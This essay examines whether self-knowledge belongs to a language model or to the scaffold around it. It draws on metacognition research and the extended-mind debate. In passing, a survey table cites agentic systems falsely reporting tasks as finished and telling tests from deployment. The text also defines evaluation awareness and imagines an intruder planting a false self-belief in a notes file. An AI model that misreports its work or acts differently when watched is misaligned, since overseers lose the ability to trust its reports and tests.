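# Self-knowledge in a language model and in the scaffolded system built around it

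## Models, scaffolds and self-knowledge: the terms and three cases

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a passage will continue. People sometimes ask such a model about itself: how sure it is of an answer, which version it is, whether someone is testing it, or what it would do in a given situation. The question may go to the network alone, which replies once. Or the network may be part of a larger program that prompts it several times, passes its answers to a second model for criticism, keeps files from one session to the next, and adds facts about the setting to each prompt. The larger program sometimes does better on questions about itself, and it is then unclear whether the self-knowledge belongs to the network, the whole program, or neither.

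Part of the answer depends on a debate in the philosophy of mind that predates these systems. It concerns the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside an organism, such as a notebook, can be parts of its mind and not only aids to it. The rest depends on experiments, which are hard to compare because researchers use the same words for different machinery.

### From network to scaffold

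In the strict sense, as Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, a language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability distribution over the next token. Generating text requires other code that uses this distribution. The simplest such code is a loop that draws one token, appends it to the input and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. An outer loop then alternates between the user's turns and the replies.

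A *call* is one request to a model and the text it generates in reply. A *bare model* is a trained network queried in a single call, with no outside memory or tools. Because even one call contains the inner loop, this term is a little looser than Shanahan's "bare-bones" model, which only outputs probabilities.

The prompt matters as much as the loop. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan describes an imaginary question-answering program called BOT. Its software silently adds a few lines before every question, introducing what follows as a conversation between a human and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent. If a user asks BOT what it is, the prompt already contains the answer.

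Many current models write out their working before they answer. They generate this *reasoning trace* in the same loop as any other text, with each token joining the input and influencing later ones. The network processes each token in one forward pass, and the result at the end of one pass can reach the start of the next only as text, so the trace works much like notes. A model that generates "that sum looks wrong, do it again" and then redoes the sum has done in one call what a program might otherwise do with two.

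There is no clean line between the model and the software around it that settles where the reasoning trace belongs. No outside program chose the trace's content, and training shaped the model's habit of writing it. But the trace is text outside the weights, and a developer can lengthen it, shorten it or switch it off. It is therefore sensible to record for every experiment whether the model could write out its reasoning before answering. This difference is easy to miss. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) compared GPT-5 at its default "medium" reasoning effort with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in its non-thinking mode. Both count as bare models, but only GPT-5 was set to produce a reasoning trace first.

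A *scaffold* (also called a harness or wrapper) is the software around a model that builds its prompts, decides when to call it, stores information and handles its outputs. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness runs through cycles of reasoning, acting and observing with no human stepping in between.

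One common component is a *critic*, a second call that judges the output of the first, using either the same model or a different one. Even when the model is the same, the critic receives only what the software puts in its prompt, normally just the answer's text, and has no access to the computation that produced it. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise observe that verification modules in general monitor outputs and not internal states.

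### Monitoring and control

Psychologists studying human memory developed a vocabulary for self-knowledge. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) splits cognitive processes into an object level, which carries out the task, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. In *monitoring*, information flows from the object level to the meta level. In *control*, the meta level changes what the object level does by starting, continuing or stopping an action. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring and control to the two ends of a telephone handset. Control needs monitoring as a separate component because it gives the meta level no information about the object level, just as speaking into a handset tells you nothing about the other party.

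A student learning vocabulary judges how well she knows a word, compares that with the mastery she thinks the exam will demand, and either studies it further or moves on. She can follow this process even when her judgment is wrong. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens cite, people told to study each item until they were sure of full marks later recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens conclude that introspective reports are data to be explained, not a direct view of the mind, but that a system may still use its introspections to guide what it does, however distorted they are.

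*Metacognition* is a system's monitoring of its own cognitive processes and its use of the result to control them. Researchers who study language models use the word much more loosely. The review *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreed definition and notes that the word often refers to simple reflection on an output followed by revision. By that usage, a program that generates a draft and then sends the instruction "improve this" might qualify, even if nothing assessed the draft.

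Testing monitoring and control separately is useful. Servajean and Servajean used confidence ratings to measure monitoring. To test control, they wrote prompts that attached a high risk to one of two possible answers. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all adjusted their answers in the appropriate direction for the stated risk. This is some evidence of control, though being equally cautious on easy and hard items would also shift the answers that way.

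### Two ways for confidence to be good

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can do very well on one and very badly on the other. The table shows two patterns of confidence for a hypothetical model that answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The lower row uses an example from Servajean and Servajean.

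| Pattern | Confidence on the 70 right answers | Confidence on the 30 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same figure every time | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tiny but reliable difference | 100% | 99% | 0.297 | 1.0 |

The calibration error here is the usual *expected calibration error*. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

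$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

In the lower row, average confidence is 99.7% and accuracy is 70%, a gap of 29.7 points. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes the AUC (area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve) as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

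The flat 70% accurately reflects the overall error rate but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. In the other pattern, treating answers rated 100% as right and those rated 99% as wrong catches every error, but a user who takes 99% at face value will believe all thirty wrong answers. Real models fall between these two patterns. In data that Steyvers and Peters plot for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, the AUC was 0.778 and the model was overconfident.

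The distinction matters for scaffolds because the two faults need different repairs. Outside software can fix the lower row with a lookup table that turns 99% into 0%, but rescaling cannot add sensitivity to a figure that never varies.

Sensitivity depends on how well the model performs the underlying task, so a scaffold that only improved the answers could change the AUC without improving the monitoring. Psychologists correct for this with *meta-d'*. The ordinary d' measures how well someone discriminates between two possibilities in the task itself, and meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings actually given. The ratio meta-d'/d' is 1 when the confidence ratings use all the information available for the decision.

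All three models had ratios between 0.5 and 1 on Servajean and Servajean's three binary classification tasks. In the task of detecting whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence, GPT-5's d' was more than double that of either other model, but its lead in the ratio was too uncertain to count as a difference of practical size. The method is designed only for binary tasks, and researchers have recently disputed whether the ratio is independent of task performance.

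The model may write the confidence figure itself, as in "70% sure", or a program may compute it from the network's token probabilities. The program can read the probability that the network assigned to its chosen answer, or ask the network whether its answer is true and read the probability of "true". According to Steyvers and Peters, studies consistently find the token probabilities more sensitive than the written statements. But nothing the model generates afterwards depends on the program's figure unless the program copies it into a later prompt.

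### Four objects of self-knowledge

Confidence concerns only one thing a system might know about itself, namely whether its answer is right. That depends on the world as much as on the system, and a scaffold can help by looking things up or running a test.

*Situational awareness* is knowledge of what one is and where one is running. It covers the model's version, its tools, the date, and whether the setting is a test or real use. Recognising a test is called *evaluation awareness*. A scaffold can supply much of this information in one sentence of the prompt, as with BOT.

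A system might also know *how it would behave*, such as whether it would refuse a certain request or which of two options it would pick. A scaffold can take a shortcut and run the model on the case to see what it does. The resulting prediction will often be accurate, but anyone else with access to the model could make it in the same way.

The last case is *what is happening inside* the network, such as which concept is active at some point or whether a hint in the prompt caused the answer. A scaffold that handles only text cannot observe this directly. To do so, it would need access to the network's activations, the internal numbers the network computes as it processes each token.

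*Privileged access* is a way of knowing about a system that is available to the system itself but not to an observer with the same outside evidence. *Introspection* is self-report that depends causally on the internal state reported. Steyvers and Peters use "introspection" more narrowly and require privileged access, because in their view it separates metacognition from theory of mind, the understanding of other minds. A system that reads its own name in a prompt has situational awareness without privileged access or introspection.

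### Three arrangements

**The notes file.** A model working through a long task can write to and read from a file. The software provides the file, but the model's output determines what goes into it and whether it is opened. Suppose the model writes "two of my last three date conversions were wrong, use code", and an hour later opens the file and uses code. This involves both monitoring and control, spread across the neural network and the disk. A customer's address in the same file is memory, but not self-knowledge.

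**The critic.** After every draft, the software sends the text to a second call with instructions to find errors, then puts the comments into the model's next prompt. This closes the loop, since the comments can change the next draft, but the software controls when this happens. If the software instead has two calls comment on each other as equals, the relation is symmetric and neither call is the meta level of the other. That arrangement is closer to the one Nelson and Narens compare to two department chairmen discussing their departments.

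**The estimator.** The software asks the same question ten times, counts how many replies agree, and shows the user "8 out of 10" beside the answer. The model never receives this score. Nelson and Narens call this a "spylike" mechanism, which has information about a system but no control over it. Their example is a time traveller who is not allowed to affect history. A user who sees a low score may ask again, in which case the score does affect what the model does next, but through the user's decision.

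### What the score belongs to

Suppose the estimator's figures separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.9, while the same model's stated confidence, requested in a single call, separates them with an AUC of 0.7. The question of the unit of analysis is whether the 0.9 measures anything the *model* knows.

Shanahan raised an early version of this issue, about belief. People had begun to use "large language model" both for the network and for products such as ChatGPT, and he thought they should distinguish the two. In his view, saying that the bare-bones network knows Burundi is south of Rwanda is a figure of speech, much like saying it of an encyclopedia. The idea of belief at least makes sense for the whole system, though a simple program like BOT still does not qualify as having beliefs. Connecting the network to sources it can consult strengthens the case for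 belief, but only for the larger system.

Some readers took this as a claim that language models are "just" next-token predictors. Shanahan later rejected that reading and said he was concerned with the proper use of words. In his view, the word "belief" is normally used for creatures that can check whether the pot is full of water, and it needs fewer caveats as a system gains vision, tools and a body.

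His argument applies only partly to self-knowledge. It relies on the network's lack of access to an outside world against which to check its words. That lack bears directly on whether an answer about Rwanda is right, but much less on whether an answer about the network's own workings is right, because those facts are inside the network.

In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, the cognitive scientist Trott objects to crediting a language model with abilities that depend on the tools attached to it. A model connected to a calculator will do better at arithmetic than one without, but reporting this as "LLMs can do arithmetic" misleads anyone who then uses a model on its own. The distinction also matters for theories of how theory of mind is learned. A plain model that passes tests of it supports the view that language alone is enough to learn it, but a model that passes only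 with a separate memory system attached does not.

Trott quotes the computational linguist Tal Linzen, who objected to "terminological creep" and held that a language model combined with a Python interpreter is no longer a language model. Linzen suggested defining a language model as a system trained with self-supervision only, which would exclude nearly every commercial chatbot because their makers fine-tune them afterwards. Trott admits that the system's outer boundary is awkward to draw, because if the software can search the web, the web itself might count as part of the system. He would draw the boundary separately for each operation and include only the components that played a part in it, such as the particular pages fetched.

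The same shift in meaning occurs in work on metacognition itself. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, use "LLM" mainly for deployed products, some with memory and tools, and then state that artificial neural networks lack monitoring and control. That may be true of the network, but it does not follow for the product, because the monitoring can be in the scaffold, as it is in the example of the critic.

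Van Duijn and colleagues treat the question as open for every capacity they discuss. A harness may add a capacity that the bare model lacks. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, adding explicit reasoning and verification steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. They suggest that metacognition may likewise arise in the system as a whole. Their survey of the evidence on self-knowledge, condensed below, contains little that supports or refutes this. They distinguish studies that score behaviour, studies that decode information from a network's activations, and studies that alter the activations or otherwise test what caused the output.

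| | Behaviour | Information in activations | Causal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare models | Growing: calibration, self-prediction | Sparse: patterns that track truthfulness | Sparse: planted concepts, checks on whether stated reasons are the real ones |
| Agentic systems | Sparse: false reports of finished tasks, telling tests from deployment | None listed | None listed |

The truthfulness patterns seem to conflict with Shanahan's 2022 claim that a bare model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth, although a pattern that correlates with truth does not amount to a judgement.

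The empty cells for agentic systems partly reflect limited access, since decoding or altering activations requires the model's weights. But much of what a scaffold does is in ordinary source code, where causal tests are easy to run. An experimenter can delete the critic and run the task again, give the critic's job to a different model, or check whether the critic's comments ever reach the prompt.

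## The extended-mind argument applied to a monitoring wrapper

Deleting the critic and running the task again shows how much a program relied on it, but does not settle whether the critic was part of what did the thinking or just a useful tool. Philosophers have argued over the human version of this question since *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) claimed that people do some of their thinking, and keep some of their beliefs, outside their heads.

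### From Tetris to a notebook

Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which shapes fall down the screen and the player has to fit them into the gaps below. A player can rotate a shape mentally or press a button to rotate it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimate that a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including 200 to select the button, and about 1,000 mentally. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to move it into position.

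In the next case, a player has a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the button does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work clearly counts as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, so the only reason to treat it differently seems to be that it lies outside the skull, and whether the skull matters is the point in dispute. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark admits that intuitions about the implant are less clear. He adds the case of a Martian born with the same circuitry, whose rotations nobody would hesitate to call mental.

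The rule behind these cases is the *parity principle*. If part of the world does a job that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, that part belongs to the cognitive process while it does that job. The principle has an obvious appeal for monitoring software. If a model is monitoring itself when it corrects a sum within one reasoning trace, the same check run as a separate call has some claim to count as self-monitoring too.

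The better-known example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the address to mind. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook. Their argument has roughly these steps:

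1. Something outside the head is part of a person's cognition if we would count it as cognition were it to do the same job inside the head.
2. A stored belief is information that stands ready to guide what a person does, as Inga's memory of the address does before she recalls it.
3. The address in Otto's notebook stands ready to guide what he does in the same way.
4. So the notebook entry is part of one of Otto's beliefs, and his mind extends beyond his head.

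The conclusion covers only stored beliefs. Clark and Chalmers allow that conscious experience may depend on the brain alone, and point out that much ordinary cognition, such as retrieving a memory, is not conscious.

Years later, the reply Clark still heard most often was one he calls the "Otto 2-step". On this view, Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and he forms a new belief about the street when he looks it up. Clark answers that one could also describe Inga as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Nobody does, because the extra belief explains nothing and Inga probably doesn't have it. She simply uses her memory, and Otto has used his notebook for so long that he uses it the same way.

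The philosopher Brie Gertler divides the extended-mind argument into a claim about processing and a claim about beliefs, and finds the second more contentious. Her distinction helps sort the three arrangements introduced earlier. A notes file stores information, like Otto's notebook. A critic and an estimator process information, so they are more like the Tetris button, and conditions written for stored beliefs fit them loosely.

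### The conditions on Otto's notebook

Not every written record qualifies. Otto always carries his notebook and checks it before saying he doesn't know something. He can find what he needs easily, and he accepts what he reads as readily as other people accept a clear memory. Clark and Chalmers add that the information is in the notebook because he consciously accepted it earlier. They were unsure about this last condition, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memory, and Clark leaves it out of his later list. By that list, a book in Otto's library at home fails. Searching Google on a phone also fails, because people do not accept the results automatically. Relying on another person usually fails too, though it might pass in rare cases.

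The table puts the model in Otto's place and asks whether each arrangement meets the conditions.

| Condition | Notes file | Critic | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Passes only if the model regularly opens it | Passes within this program: it runs on every draft | Fails: it runs on every question, but the model cannot use it |
| Easy access | Passes if a search finds the right entry | Partly: comments arrive only when the software sends them | Fails |
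| Automatic endorsement | Passes if the model acts on entries by default | Usually fails: the model should weigh the comments | Fails: the model receives nothing to endorse |
| Past endorsement | Passes for entries the model wrote | Fails: each comment is new | Fails: each score is new |

Availability is hard to judge. A model with a notes file may answer without opening it, whereas Otto never answers without consulting his notebook. A reasoning trace that contains "I should check my notes for earlier mistakes" is also an explicit case of the Otto 2-step. A developer can fix both problems by making the software paste the file into every prompt, but then the model no longer looks up the notes itself.

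Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real cognition has to be portable, a package that a person can bring to any task. They accept part of it and answer that an engineer who always wears a slide rule on his belt has a portable aid. The resource must generally be there when needed, but occasional loss is acceptable, since brains also lose capacities in sleep and drunkenness. Otto is in one place at a time, whereas the weights of a commercial model may be serving thousands of programs at once, most of them without this file. The file can be constantly available only to one running program, so that run, and not the network in general, would have to be the thing that extends.

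Easy access can depend on how a text is divided for searching. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy by searching his publications and giving the passages it finds to a GPT model. The system stored the same texts twice, once as 7,931 paragraphs and once as 1,086 longer sections. It correctly answered a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when it searched the paragraphs, because the top result mentioned the cat. When it searched the sections, none of the results mentioned Lolo, and the model failed to recognise that Clark had a cat. A search could just as easily miss an entry about a model's own mistakes in a long file.

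Automatic endorsement requires the model to trust the monitor's report, even when that report casts doubt on the answer under review. Someone who feels that a name is on the tip of her tongue does not usually question the feeling, and a confidence figure in a model's prompt could work the same way if the model acted on it by default. A critic's comments, like a colleague's, need to be assessed, because a bad critic will spoil good answers if the model accepts every comment. If the software blocks the reply until the critic approves, the model's acceptance plays no part.

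Past endorsement deserves more weight here than "The Extended Mind" gives it. Suppose an intruder adds the line "your date conversions are always right" to the notes file. If the model regularly opens the file and trusts it, then by the other three conditions the line counts as the system's belief about itself. That is not absurd, since people can have false memories planted in them. But meeting the conditions then establishes at most that the system has a belief about itself, which could be false or have come from a stranger.

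The parity principle can still be applied directly to the critic and the estimator. In the coupled systems Clark and Chalmers describe, all the parts play an active causal role and jointly govern behaviour. A critic whose comments change the next draft meets this description. An estimator that only shows its score to the user doesn't, but one that withheld any answer scoring below 5 out of 10 would.

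### Who opens the notebook

It is obvious whose mind extends in Otto's case, but Smart and colleagues found it much less obvious for their own system, Digital Andy. The system stores passages from 58 publications, which total nearly a million words. When a user types a question, a desktop application converts it into a list of numbers representing its meaning and finds the stored passages with the closest numbers. It then sends the model a prompt containing the passages, the question and some instructions. The name "Digital Andy" refers to the model and the passages, but not the application.

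Like Otto, a neural network relies on information that it does not hold internally. This parallel raises two doubts, which Smart and colleagues call the redundancy problem and the agency problem.

They found the redundancy by putting 20 questions to GPT-3.5 with and without the search. With the search off and a standard prompt, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. When told to impersonate Andy Clark, still without the search, it identified Otto correctly, so the information must already have been in the weights. Otto, by contrast, presumably has no internal record of the address in his notebook.

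Smart and colleagues think this barely weakens the argument. Inga might use a notebook too, and a person who can multiply 777 by 999 mentally may still use paper. Having another method available doesn't change the status of the method used. It would matter if the model ignored the passages, but they have some evidence that it did not. When asked about the Dark Room Problem, a puzzle for predictive processing (the theory that brains work by predicting their input), the model with retrieved sections made the connection to that theory, while the impersonating model missed it. This evidence is thin because Smart and colleagues judged the answers informally and took only the first reply to each question.

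A notes file allows a sharper check. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Similarly, one could start two runs of a model that differ only in one line of the file. In one run, the line describes the model's date conversions as unreliable, and in the other, as sound. If both runs then convert dates by the same method, the line has no effect on the conversions.

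The agency problem is more serious. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, but Digital Andy's model triggers nothing. The application accepts the question, runs the search, calls the model and collects the reply. Smart and colleagues ask why the application should then count as part of the model's extended system when the model could just as well count as part of the application's. The flow of information doesn't favour either reading.

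Smart and colleagues put the difficulty to Digital Andy as a case in which someone called George retrieves information for Otto. Digital Andy's reply suggested that Otto's mind could still be extended. They are willing to agree if George responds to Otto's requests or watches him closely enough to anticipate what he needs, but the application does neither for the model. They conclude that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended AI system, though they note in a footnote that they disagree among themselves about how important this problem is and that the view given is the lead author's.

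They propose *active retrieval* as a way out, in which the model searches only when its own knowledge looks inadequate. They say this rests on a sort of metacognitive judgement, based on the token probabilities of a first attempt at the answer. This moves the difficulty elsewhere, because the network only outputs probabilities, and other code has to compare them with a threshold and start the search. So in a system built this way, the part that looks most like metacognition may be outside the model. A clearer case is a model that generates the request itself, as text that the software then carries out, which is how the notes file works. The critic and the estimator are both in Digital Andy's position.

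There is some reason to doubt that it matters which part of the system calls for a review. A developer could let the model trigger one by generating a certain phrase, and the same comments would reach the same prompt. Human memories can also come back without being sought. A smell can remind someone of a kitchen they weren't trying to remember, and the memory is still theirs. A defender of the extended mind can't reply that the trigger in that case was inside the person, because the parity principle forbids appeals to what is inside. The defender therefore needs some other way to say whose retrieval it was.

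### Looking for a centre

One possible requirement for a scaffold to extend a mind is that the whole has an organised centre. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use the phrase to describe a person writing. Pen and paper or a keyboard and screen help to produce the words, but the writer is "the organized center of the scaffolded subject". They don't present this as a general requirement, but their account of agency suggests why a language model would have trouble meeting such a requirement.

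In their view, an agent must produce or sustain itself, act by norms that arise from doing so, and initiate its own interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it because sugar helps it sustain itself, and it initiates the swimming. A language model depends on people to build and run it, its training goals come from outside, and it mostly reacts to prompts. They even find it hard to say what the system is, since it could be the input, the fixed operations that transform the input, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

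Scaffolds help with one of the three conditions, because feeding a model's outputs back to it makes the model more of a source of what happens next. But outside help does not always make the recipient an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a nurse caring for a hospital patient, where the care serves the patient's own norms but the patient is not the one acting. A critic that runs on the software's schedule is rather like the nurse, in that it can help the model without making the model an agent.

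Clark, like Barandiaran and Almendros, discusses the film *Memento*, whose hero, Leonard, cannot form new memories and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. Clark sides with Leonard against a character who tells Leonard that he doesn't know anything. Barandiaran and Almendros compare GPT to Leonard because it keeps only what comes back to it as text. But Leonard's notes restore an agency that he had before his amnesia, and he supplied the quest himself, so the comparison is less flattering to GPT than it seems.

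This very demanding standard comes from theories that tie mind closely to life. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that anyone who takes thinking to be information processing can comfortably call language models agents. Smart and colleagues offer a way to avoid the dispute by speaking of extended computation instead of mind. Philosophers have also applied the idea of extended computation to how tuna swim.

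A more modest test might take the centre to be the most complex part of the system. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that in the classic examples of extension, the brain is far more complex than the notebook or the calculator. By this test the network is the centre of most scaffolds, because the code around it may be only a few hundred lines. Yet that code controls when the network runs, so complexity and control pick out different parts of the scaffold. In the notebook example, both pick out Otto, who is the most complex part of his system and also opens the notebook. If a scaffold's critic is a second large model, complexity does not single out one centre.

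### Being connected and being a part

Even if someone finds a satisfactory centre, the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa would still object that the argument confuses coupling with constitution. An object and a thinker can affect each other without the object becoming part of the thinking. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, makes a related point about explanation. Nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

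Clark and Chalmers are open to this charge when they say that removing the external component lowers a person's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. Deleting a critic may well lower a program's accuracy, but so would cutting off the power supply, which plays no part in monitoring the answers.

Defenders reply that coupling was never meant to be sufficient. Otto's notebook counts because its entry carries the information that the museum is on 53rd Street and guides him as a belief with that content would. A critic's comment, unlike electricity, has this kind of role, since it carries information about what is wrong with the draft and guides the revision. This reply seems fair, but it makes the argument depend on whether the outside part really plays the same role as an inner one. Adams and Aizawa had already given two reasons in 2001 to think that it does not, and Clark answers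 both.

One objection is that science should group things by how they work. Human memory has regularities, such as better recall for the first and last items in a list, and the objection's proponents doubted that any such regularities cover people together with their notebooks, photo albums and address files. Clark replies that nobody can rule them out without empirical research, and that the brain's own processes may be just as mixed. For example, conscious seeing and the unconscious use of vision to guide the hand may involve very different computations.

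This objection is weaker against a scaffold than against Otto. Otto has to find a page and read it with his eyes, which is unlike remembering. Van Duijn and colleagues liken a model's context window, the text it can process at once, to working memory, its weights to long-term memory, and the harness's stored files to the notebook. Once a line from a notes file is in the context window, it goes through the same network as a line the model has just generated, and the difference between them is how they got there.

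Adams and Aizawa's other reason is that marks on paper mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. Clark doubts that this distinction is clear, but thinks his case survives it. People can reason by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets, even though an overlap means shared members only by convention. Adams and Aizawa concede that it is unclear how far every state in a cognitive process must have meaning of its own. Clark thinks the most one can fairly demand is that the conventional meanings connect somewhere with meanings that don't depend on convention.

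Otto satisfies that demand because he has a brain, but a model with a notes file may not satisfy it. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that a language model's outputs get their meaning from its training text, which got it from the people who wrote it. If so, the network and the file both have borrowed meaning, which removes the contrast between inside and outside. It also leaves no part of the system with meaning of its own for the rest to connect with, unless one counts the user. Someone persuaded by Adams and Aizawa should therefore doubt that there is any cognition here to extend, with or without a scaffold.

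### The embedded alternative

Rupert argues that the facts behind extended cognition support a less radical view. On the *embedded* view, thinking depends heavily, and sometimes surprisingly, on props outside the organism, but those props are not part of the thinking. He describes someone who wants to speak to a friend, the only other living thing in the room. The person can find the friend with a quick look for signs of life and doesn't need a detailed mental picture of the room. The room makes the problem simple, but it doesn't follow that the room is part of the person's mind.

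When the extended and embedded views both explain the same behaviour, Rupert would keep the familiar boundary, because a theory should not be revised without a reason. He thinks extended cognition at best redescribes results that the embedded view already handles. Supporters of extended cognition therefore have to show that it explains something better.

Clark and Chalmers think the entries in Otto's notebook can count as his beliefs, because this makes his actions simpler to explain. His desire to see the exhibition and his belief about the address are enough to explain his walk. Mentioning the notebook in that explanation, and in those of all his other actions, would be redundant because the notebook is always there.

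That argument is weaker for scaffolds, which developers change often. When a program repeats an error that its notes should have warned about, developers have to find out whether the entry was missing, the search failed to find it, or the model read it and ignored it. Saying "the system forgot" doesn't distinguish these cases. Researchers who keep the model and swap the scaffold also need separate terms for the two. The embedded description is more useful for this kind of work, and it leaves nothing out. On that description, the software gave the model a report about its earlier output, and the model's next output changed. Someone who only uses the finished product has less need for the distinction and may reasonably say that the product knows when it is likely to be wrong.

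Rupert sets aside cases of group cognition. Edwin Hutchins studied the team that navigates a large ship and argued that the team as a whole can remember or perceive things that no member does. Rupert doesn't dismiss this possibility, but he thinks we understand mental states in groups much less well than those in individuals. A drafting call, a critic and a program passing messages between them resemble Hutchins's crew at least as much as they resemble a man with a notebook. If they do form a cognitive system, it may be one that no single part had to begin with, in which case "extension" is the wrong word for it.

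### How large a mind

Rupert also warns that a loose rule for joining things into one system would produce far too many systems, many of them very short-lived, or a single enormous one, since everything is related to everything else in some way. Short-lived systems are easy to produce in software, where a critic call may last four seconds. A loose rule would also include any user who reacts to the estimator's score, and perhaps whatever that user looked up first.

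The conditions on Otto's notebook are meant to prevent this, and they give moderate results for people. But Clark and Chalmers also count temporary additions. They imagine a module for extra short-term memory that people could plug into their brains when they need it. While it is plugged in, they say, the processes involving it are as cognitive as if it had always been there. A critic that a developer attaches for one afternoon would therefore count during that afternoon, even though it fails the condition of constant availability. The conditions, which Clark calls rough and ready, suit a man whose circumstances seldom change but are a poor guide to software whose parts someone can add or remove between calls.

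Even if every reply to its critics succeeded, the argument would show at most that some scaffolds form a larger cognitive system together with the model. The best candidate is a notes file that the model writes, opens regularly and acts on. A critic whose comments steer the next draft is a weaker candidate. Suppose the entry "two of my last three date conversions were wrong, use code" is part of such a system. If Otto had written something similar about his own arithmetic, "my" would clearly refer to Otto, because he was a subject with beliefs about himself before he owned a notebook. The model's entry, by contrast, describes work that the network and the software did together, and any other model could read and use the file. Even if the larger system has a belief about its own errors, it does not follow that the model has that belief, and the parity principle cannot settle whether the entry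 gives the model any knowledge of itself.

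## What would make the monitoring the model's own

Clark and Chalmers thought that Otto himself, and not only his mind, extends into the notebook, and they described him as a coupling of a biological organism with outside resources. If they are right, a note about Otto in the notebook is part of the person it describes, and a note about a model in its notes file might likewise be part of the model. Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, argues that selves cannot extend but leaves open whether minds do.

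### Two Ottos

The philosopher Kengo Miyazono had raised the problem using John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a set of rules to produce replies in Chinese. A common response is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man and rules does. Miyazono argued that, by the same reasoning, the belief in the notebook belongs to the system of Otto and the notebook, not to Otto himself. The philosopher Milojevic replied that Otto has become that system.

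Harris thinks that Otto cannot have become the combination of man and notebook, which Harris calls N-Otto. Once Otto starts using the notebook, there is also still a man with a failing memory who reads it, whom Harris calls B-Otto. Both continue the mental life of the man who had no notebook, but they differ from each other, so they can't both be him. Philosophers added a rule against such branching to theories of personal identity because of cases like a surgeon transplanting the two halves of one brain into two bodies. Under that rule, N-Otto is not the earlier Otto. Harris gets the same result from theories that base identity on psychological continuity, on a person's life story and on the brain. The problem also arises in other examples, because a coupled system always contains the organism it started from.

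One reply is that the earlier person is identical to whichever later candidate continues him most closely. Harris answers that N-Otto has a far better memory than the earlier Otto, which counts against their being the same person, though he admits that some version of this theory might allow a few selves to extend. He also acknowledges in a footnote that the rule against branching stops B-Otto from being the earlier Otto too. That is hard to accept, because buying a notebook doesn't end a person's existence. The obvious fix is to ignore any candidate that merely contains the original person, but then B-Otto is the earlier Otto and N-Otto still isn't, which supports Harris's conclusion.

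The branching is easy to see in software. The network that existed before a developer attached a notes file still exists afterwards, and the developer can call it without the file. If anything gains a belief about its own errors from the file, it is the combination of the two. Harris accepts that such hybrid subjects may exist, so the combination could still have self-knowledge. His argument only rules out attributing that knowledge to the network. It also assumes that there was a subject to begin with, as there was with Otto. For someone who thinks a bare network has no beliefs, the combination is the only candidate, and Harris's argument does not count against it.

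According to Gertler, a self in the core philosophical sense consists of states to which the subject has a unique kind of access. Anyone can pick up Otto's notebook, so it isn't part of his self.

### A notebook about oneself

Carter and Pritchard (2018), in *Extended Self-Knowledge*, test that idea on a version of Otto who uses his notebook to record his own beliefs, feelings and desires, which he would otherwise forget. People usually know their own minds directly, without having to notice something else first, and they do it by introspection, which doesn't work on anyone else's mind. Others normally take their word for what is on their minds. This Otto seems to have none of these advantages. He has to look at a page, which Inga can read as easily as he can. If a lot depended on whether he really held some belief, we would want to see the page ourselves.

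Carter and Pritchard reply that if Otto consults the notebook as automatically and uncritically as Inga consults her memory, as the example assumes, his knowledge is as direct and authoritative as hers. They concede that it isn't private, since someone else could find out the same thing in the same way. But the usual conditions on introspection allow this, because they require only that it produce judgements about mental states, about one's own mind only, and about one's current mental life.

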